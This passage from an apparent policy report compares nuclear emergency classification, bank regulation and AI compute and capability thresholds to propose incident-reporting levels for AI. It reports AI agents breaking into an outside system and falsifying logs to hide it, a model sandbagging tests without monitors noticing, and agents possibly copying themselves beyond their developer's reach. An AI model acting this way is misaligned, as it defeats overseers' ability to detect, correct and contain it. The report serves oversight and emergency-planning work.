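The same goes for the investigation that follows a first report. An anonymous commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigators, and wanted them to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, compelled by law once an incident passes a set level of severity. The comment carries no authority, but the point is sound. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and readers have good reason to believe them.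 But they could examine only what OpenAI had invited them to examine, which did not include the days when the company was deciding whom to tell.

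## Nuclear accidents: emergency classes and early notification

OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia about an intrusion that it had already documented. An American nuclear plant that declares an emergency must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes. That deadline was set after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the people who needed information received it late or received incorrect information. Warnings failed in other ways during later accidents in the Soviet Union and Japan.

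### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light in the control room had gone out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

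The operators declared an emergency almost three hours after the valve stuck. When staff called the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, they reached an answering service, so the NRC didn't learn of the accident until the office opened at 7:45. Two days later, a helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour just above the plant's chimney. NRC officials near Washington thought the reading came from ground level and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left the area, although the average dose nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray.

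A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The authorities knew of the disaster but told no foreign government, and they waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff there first suspected their own reactor, but Swedish experts worked out from the winds that the material had come from the Soviet Union. Moscow issued a brief statement that evening. The delay mattered because radioactive iodine in fresh milk is most dangerous in the first weeks. Thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer, many of them because they drank contaminated milk.

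Japan's government tried to warn people in 2011, but much of what it knew never reached them. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, including to many of its instruments. That evening the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. A parliamentary commission later found that only about 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident by then. Officials also had computer forecasts of where radiation would spread, but they did not publish them until 23 March, by which time some evacuees had moved into the path of the fallout. TEPCO, the plant's operator, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word.

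A reporting deadline would have fixed only some of this. The operators at Three Mile Island took hours to realize they had an emergency to report, and nobody could have enforced a deadline against the Soviet government.

### The four American emergency classes

In 1980 the NRC adopted four emergency classes. Every plant keeps a list of readings and events, called emergency action levels, that determine the class, so an operator can look it up instead of debating how serious the event is. The examples below follow guidance that the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wrote and the NRC endorsed. For comparison, an average American receives about 620 millirems of radiation a year from all sources.

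| Class | Condition of the plant | Radiation | Power for safety equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of unusual event | Safety may be declining | Release at twice the permitted limit for an hour | No outside power for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so | 10 millirems at the site boundary | Only one source left for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | 100 millirems at the site boundary | No power from any source for 15 minutes |
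| General emergency | The core is melting or about to, and radiation may escape the building | 1,000 millirems at the site boundary | No power from any source, and little prospect of restoring it in time |

Operators also classify emergencies by the condition of the three barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. Damage to either of the first two triggers an alert. If any two barriers are failing, the plant is in a site area emergency. If two have failed and the third is in danger of failing, it is in a general emergency.

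The deadlines come from the NRC's regulations as they stood before the overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. Under Appendix E to Part 50, a plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the readings becoming available to its operators, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Section 50.72 requires it to tell the NRC immediately after that, and no more than an hour after the declaration. Local authorities come first because they run the sirens and the buses. The first 15 minutes count even if nobody has understood the readings, so an operator who overlooks a gauge for two hours has missed the deadline.

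Officials plan much of the response in advance. This includes how to shelter or evacuate people within about 10 miles of the plant who might breathe in radioactive material. Within about 50 miles, they plan how to keep contaminated food and water away from the public. In a general emergency, the plant's operator recommends what people should do, and the state or county decides.

Each plant holds a full exercise with state and local authorities at least every two years. The NRC assesses the plant's staff, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the off-site response. If serious gaps in preparedness remain after four months, the NRC can shut the reactor down. Local governments also have influence over emergency planning. In the 1980s Suffolk County, on Long Island, argued that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in planning for the newly built Shoreham plant,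 which never entered commercial operation.

No American plant has declared a general emergency since 1979, so most staff get their only practice from exercises. These can give false confidence if the scenarios are too easy. Japan held regular drills before 2011, but they did not prepare people for an earthquake, a tsunami and several failing reactors at once.

### The Convention on Early Notification

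Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. Under the convention, if radioactive material from an accident may cross a border and endanger people there, the state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that could be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear affairs. It must also notify the IAEA itself.

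The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the expected course, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public. It has to send updates as the situation develops. Each member must also name a contact point that is available around the clock, which is sensible given that staff checked the Australian inbox once a day.

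The Convention has large gaps. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The state where the accident happened judges whether it could matter to other countries, and the duty to notify does not cover an accident whose effects stay inside one country. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The Convention does not empower the IAEA to inspect the site or punish a government that fails to report.

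Japan sent the IAEA regular information about Fukushima, but in April 2011 South Korea complained that it had received no warning before TEPCO released contaminated water into the sea. A worse case came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew the source, and none accepted responsibility. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex called Mayak. Other countries had raised the alarm, as they had in 1986, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

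### Proposals for AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to AI dangers, including loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, recommended in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. These measures would make an emergency less likely, but officials also need to know what to do once one begins.

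Gruetzemacher (2026) focuses on that later stage. He divides the response into containing the AI system and neutralising the threat, and adds a longer programme to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient. But he uses the narrower definition of loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control. A plan that began only at that point would be like a nuclear plan that had a general emergency class but no lower classes.

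A graded definition is more useful for deciding when to call someone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases by severity and persistence, from deviation to bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation, Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use.

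RAND has also run exercises in which participants play senior US officials at a National Security Council meeting during an AI crisis. The exercises test what leaders would decide after learning of one, but not whether a developer's night shift could reach the right official. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a meeting of specialists, concluded that people detect AI incidents too late and that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

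China has put some of this in an official document. A national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). China also classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, which should make it easier to use existing emergency services.

Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become persistent as businesses connect AI agents to complex systems. If so, an AI emergency plan will need to handle many small events as well as a rare disaster. The nuclear classes do this well, because an "unusual event", the lowest class, prompts a telephone call rather than an evacuation.

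### An illustrative four-level scale for AI

The scale below is an illustration, and no government or developer has adopted it. It is based on nuclear emergency classification, in which a finding determines the emergency level and that level determines who must be notified.

| Level | Finding | Whom the developer tells, and when | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent exceeds its authorisation but stays inside the developer's own systems | A public authority, in a monthly summary | The developer stops the agent and keeps the records |
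| 2 | An agent has entered someone else's system, and the developer can show that it has stopped every copy | The owner and the authority, within 72 hours | The owner looks for damage and changes passwords |
| 3 | An agent has entered someone else's system, and either the developer cannot show that it has stopped every copy or the system runs an essential service | The owner, the authority and the companies hosting the agent, within one hour | The developer suspends similar agents, and the authority warns likely targets |
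| 4 | An AI system is causing catastrophic harm or soon will, and nobody can reliably stop it | Everyone listed for Level 3 and the national emergency centre, within 15 minutes | The government uses its emergency powers and warns other countries |

The Hugging Face intrusion would have started at Level 3. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and OpenAI could not show that it had stopped them because it had not yet linked them to the attack. The intrusion would not have reached Level 4, because Hugging Face's staff ended it and it caused no catastrophic harm. After OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July, it would have kept the incident at Level 3 until it had checked where else they had been. This caution would have been justified, since the company later found that the agents had also used four accounts on outside services. After that check,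 it could have lowered the incident to Level 2.

The intrusion is harder to place on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it did its damage outside the test, so Level 2 fits better.

If the one-hour deadline had run from 20 July, OpenAI could have met it and still been a week too late to help Hugging Face stop the attack. A rule modelled on the nuclear one would start the hour when the developer's monitoring first flagged the agents' behaviour. The law would also have to require that monitoring, as the NRC requires nuclear plants to have instruments.

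Governments and AI developers could easily copy the exercises used for nuclear emergencies. In a drill, an official could tell a developer on a Saturday night that one of its agents was inside a hospital's network. The developer would have to find the agent, cut it off, revoke its passwords and contact the hospital, while the official tried to contact other hospitals. The drill would cost little and would quickly show if nobody was checking an inbox meant for alerts.

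### The US-China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, similar to the Convention's network of contact points. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue to form part of the two countries' trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The agreement on the incident channel followed on 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, and the White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

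The two governments' texts are short and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments promised a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said "in November".

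Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

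Neither government has published the details needed to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. In that case, a confused first message would be much more dangerous than it was in Pennsylvania.

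Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought one might follow when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

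Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. This is a serious obstacle for the United States, which has no federal rule. California judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below its own reporting threshold. Officials at the American end of the channel might therefore learn of a similar breach from the news rather than from the company.

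Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But politics can interrupt even a narrow forum. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An emergency contact suspended during a political crisis would be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most likely.

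Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said the next day the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would start.

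It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, so the Shenzhen summit had evidently not replaced it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th, but no public account shows that they held it. They may have met without announcing it immediately, since China's commerce ministry disclosed the September dialogue only after the trade talks had ended. There is also no public sign that the incident channel has begun operating.

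### What a reactor has that an AI incident may lack

A reactor stays in one place, so officials can set an emergency zone around it years before an accident. An AI agent may run on rented computers in one country while it breaks into a system in another. Instead of a zone, planners could list the companies that host a developer's agents and the organisations those agents can reach. The list would help with a known product, but it would not cover an open-weight model run by someone unknown to the planners.

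The nuclear classes also rely on measurements that mean the same thing at every plant, such as a dose of a thousand millirems at the boundary. AI developers have no common unit for how far an agent has escaped control. Their records may also be unreliable. VOA cited a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. The light at Three Mile Island misled operators because it was poorly designed, but an AI agent may be able to alter the evidence itself. Developers therefore need to keep at least one set of records that their agents cannot change.

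Engineers know roughly how a reactor accident develops. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat, though less than 1% of full power after about a day, and the task is to keep the fuel cool. That task was clear even at Fukushima, where it was extremely hard. An AI developer can switch off the agents on its own computers, but if one of them has copied a model elsewhere, there may be no way to be certain that the incident is over. Under the illustrative scale, such an incident might stay at Level 3 for months because nobody could prove that no copy was running.

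Radiation can also be detected across borders, which makes it difficult for states to hide an accident from each other. Sweden's Forsmark plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident. In July 2026, Hugging Face staff similarly noticed an attack that OpenAI had missed, but the two organisations that Anthropic contacted that month about intrusions by its own models had noticed nothing.

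## Danger thresholds for AI models: computing power and capability

A nuclear operator can look up the instrument reading at which an event becomes a general emergency. No instrument measures the danger of an AI model, so lawmakers and companies rely on two substitutes. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Lawmakers mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers a statute covers, while developers use capability thresholds to decide which protections a model needs.

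### Where the statutes draw the line

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A company can contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

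California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Their definitions are worded almost identically in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315. None of the three laws lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, or lets a regulator add a dangerous model below it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore outside all three laws, whatever it can do.

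| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the heavier duties | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic on the computer's version of decimals) | None | The Commission must amend it when technical progress makes this necessary |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than $500 million in the previous year | A state department recommends changes every year, starting by January 2027 |
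| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The new state office can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The state emergency agency can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 |

The revenue test determines how much a company has to do. In all three states, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that figure, so a large company cannot avoid these extra duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. New York originally based this test on computing power as well, but switched to California's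 revenue figure in 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

California's legislators tied the stricter duties to revenue to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and owe only the basic duties. The legislators partly conceded this, writing in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

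### Estimating the computing power behind a model

A simple formula gives a good first estimate of the operations in a training run:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

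Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the European threshold, which the same model would cross with about 24 trillion tokens. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is twelve times the European threshold and just over the American one.

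For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24. A model's advertised size can therefore be very misleading.

The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can do this sum before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act's recitals rely on this, since training takes so much planning that companies should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. SB 53 likewise directs the state to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Capability thresholds do badly by these standards because nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute thresholds do well on the first two, but outsiders can check the sum only if they know N and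 D, which the developers of leading models rarely publish.

### Why training compute is becoming a weaker guide

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The American statutes expressly include this computation, and the European one covers all computation used in training, but an estimate based on the original data omits it. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them. Generating each token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6, which adds 5.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^25. The model now exceeds the European threshold even though its size hasn't changed, and only its developer knows how much reinforcement learning was done.

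The total number of training operations also doesn't indicate which tasks the model practised. Two models could be trained with the same number of operations, one mainly on solving school mathematics problems and the other mainly on breaking into computers.

None of these thresholds includes the computation that people use to run a model after training. A user can let a model work longer on each problem or run many copies at once. If one attempt has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw in a program, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of finding it. A well-funded attacker can therefore do far more with a model without changing its training compute.

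Training methods also become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, so a dangerous new model would fall outside the American laws. Meanwhile, spending on AI pushes more ordinary models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will presumably be well behind the leading models of the time.

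Regulators could keep updating the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold, but it was still in force in July 2026, when a handful of models had already been trained with more than ten times that much compute. In the American states, an official can only recommend a change, which the legislature would then have to pass. A compute threshold is still a sensible way to decide who has to test a model, but it is a bad way to decide whether the model is safe to release.

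### What High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2 mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for this second decision. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a model has High capability if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The company promises protections before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one, because such a model could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

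In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers substantial help with known weapons for people who have only basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help in creating novel weapons that could do much more damage. OpenAI's scale looks similar, as it also has a lower level for familiar dangers and a higher one for new ones. But nobody has published a test showing that a model at CB-2 would also be Critical under OpenAI's definition, or the reverse.

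### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI could see its models approaching these levels in cybersecurity well before Astra. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and a later model scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

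Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI issued the first warning about the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and planned tests with government agencies. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it acted without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

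On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The threshold was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, which had not involved Astra. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

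On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

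OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, the one use that was limited, and OpenAI planned to include more defenders later. For other users, the company relied on Astra to refuse harmful requests and on automated monitoring to catch what it did not refuse. In tests with requests designed to get past its protections, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring might have stopped some of the requests that Astra did not refuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the protections could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

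The definition left OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation. It refers to "many" well-defended systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to launch sooner could have argued that two are not many and kept Astra at High. OpenAI deserves some credit for reading its own rule strictly, but it also decided for itself which protections were enough and when to resume training. Some of those decisions came late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

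OpenAI has since proposed moving the check earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this document to be a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

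### Promises to stop, and exceptions for rivals

A threshold matters because of what a company promises to do once a model crosses it, and both companies have weakened those promises. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, while the current one has two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, interpreted the old Critical level to mean that the company should stop training the model. Under the current framework, OpenAI can continue training a Critical model and release it if the protections are good enough. AI News reported that the company can also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

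In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not make its protections keep up with its models. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The best defence of such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, making everyone less safe. This is a serious argument, but any company can use it at any time, because a rival is nearly always close behind. A promise with this exception is weakest when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

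In the summer of 2026, the companies did better than they had promised. OpenAI held back training for weeks at considerable cost, and Anthropic halted its hacking tests. But both were reacting to breaches that had already happened, and a written trigger is supposed to make a company stop before anyone is harmed.

### Attempts at common thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with it, but had no legal consequence. Governments at the summit agreed to work towards shared thresholds, but two years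 later the companies were still using different ones.

The European Code of Practice of 2025, which is backed by a binding law, goes further. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. But each signatory writes its own tiers, so the Code sets no common threshold for any of the four dangers.

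As a result, OpenAI now works with two sets of definitions. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the European Code. This document is tied to the legal compute thresholds. The company's Preparedness Framework, which governed Astra, is not tied to those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently.

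American state laws also leave the thresholds to the companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as following the same template as the other two, and all three define catastrophic risk by the same numbers of casualties and dollars. Each requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model could cause such harm. New York can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, but violations are much harder to prove when the thresholds are vague, so the penalty may encourage companies to write vague ones. The audits in Illinois will not correct this, because auditors check whether a developer has complied, not whether its thresholds are sensible.

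Technical groups have concentrated on methods. The Frontier Model Forum published reports in 2025 on how its members assess dangerous capabilities and choose protections, and government institutes from several countries tested models together to compare their techniques. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. This groundwork is useful because a shared threshold is of little use if two laboratories get different results from the same model. The NSA's definition of a "covered frontier model" comes closest to a single capability threshold for the whole industry, but companies submit models voluntarily and the definition is not public.

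### For and against shared thresholds

The simplest argument for a shared threshold is that it would let people compare models. If "Critical" meant the same thing at every company, a government could tell which of two new models needed attention first, and an official who received a warning from one developer would know what to ask the others.

Shared thresholds would also remove the reward for lax definitions. Two companies might train equally capable models, each able to break into three of five well-defended systems. One company counts three as "many" and delays its release for a month to build protections. The other does not, so it releases at once and wins the customers. The stricter company then has a strong reason to loosen its definition next time. The exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote into their policies show that both feel this pressure. A threshold that bound every company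 would relieve that pressure and make the exceptions harder to justify.

Many researchers would object that the tests are too immature to base rules on. Astra got a perfect score on a public test, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model, and OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. If a law had set the limit at 90% on that test, developers would have spent months arguing about a number that meant little. This is much less of a problem if the rule describes a finding instead of a score. "The model took control of a fully updated, widely used operating system without human help" will mean roughly the same thing in five years, whichever test produces the evidence. Such a rule is harder to write for biological weapons, because no one can responsibly run the decisive experiment, so it would still have to rely on harmless substitutes.

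A bad capability threshold might also be hard to replace once adopted. The European compute threshold has stayed in place even though models have outgrown it. A threshold could also give companies an excuse to do no more than the rule demands. Lawmakers can limit both problems by putting only the outcome in the statute, letting a technical body revise the tests every year, and treating the shared threshold as a minimum, much as bank regulators set minimum capital levels that banks may exceed. The technical body would need enough staff and money, which CAISI currently lacks.

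The hardest objection is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to do so, could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. This is not a reason to prefer a company's private thresholds, which have the same weakness. But a shared test could make the problem worse, because a single leak of the questions would make every developer's results unreliable. Evaluators could share the definition of the threshold while keeping several secret sets of questions and replacing them often. They could also check test results against what the model does in ordinary use.

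Even then, a low score would be weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails to break into a system may have held back. A shared rule should therefore apply when evaluators cannot rule out the dangerous capability, the standard OpenAI used in its first warning about Astra. But evaluators may never be able to rule anything out, in which case every new model would end up under the strictest controls. This would be tolerable for advanced hacking, since most customers never need it and defenders can apply for access. It would be much more disruptive in biology, where the knowledge that could help a weapons maker overlaps with what thousands of ordinary researchers use every day.

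## Bank capital rules, stress tests and plans for failure

When OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, it chose for itself what to do next. A bank that crosses a legal threshold has much less choice, because American law sets out what the bank and its regulator must do at each level. Congress added most of these rules after the crises of the 1980s and 2008. They have not always worked. In March 2023, a bank with more capital than the rules required failed two days after announcing a loss.

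### How one bank's failure spreads

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends much of the money for years. It cannot repay everyone at once, so depositors who hear of trouble have good reason to withdraw before others do. The damage then spreads to other banks, starting with those that lent to the failing bank and lose money. If the failing bank sells bonds in a hurry, their price falls, and every other bank that holds the same bonds loses money too. Customers of similar banks may also withdraw their money as a precaution.

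The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of the usual dollar. Within about a week investors took roughly $300 billion out of similar funds, many of which had lent Lehman nothing. Businesses that had borrowed from those funds to cover everyday costs struggled to keep borrowing, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds.

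Before 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. Afterwards they made banks rely more on their owners' money and less on borrowing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added yearly stress tests, plans for failure and a council to watch the whole system. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI governance is still at the pre-2008 stage, because its tools deal with one model or one release at a time. A jailbreak that works on one developer's agents, for example, might work on similar agents at other companies before any of them could respond.

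### The capital ratio

Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. It measures how much the bank can lose before its depositors and lenders lose money too, and it need not be held as cash. Total capital, the broadest measure, also includes some long-term debt whose holders take losses before depositors do.

Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets, but they give riskier assets more weight:

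capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

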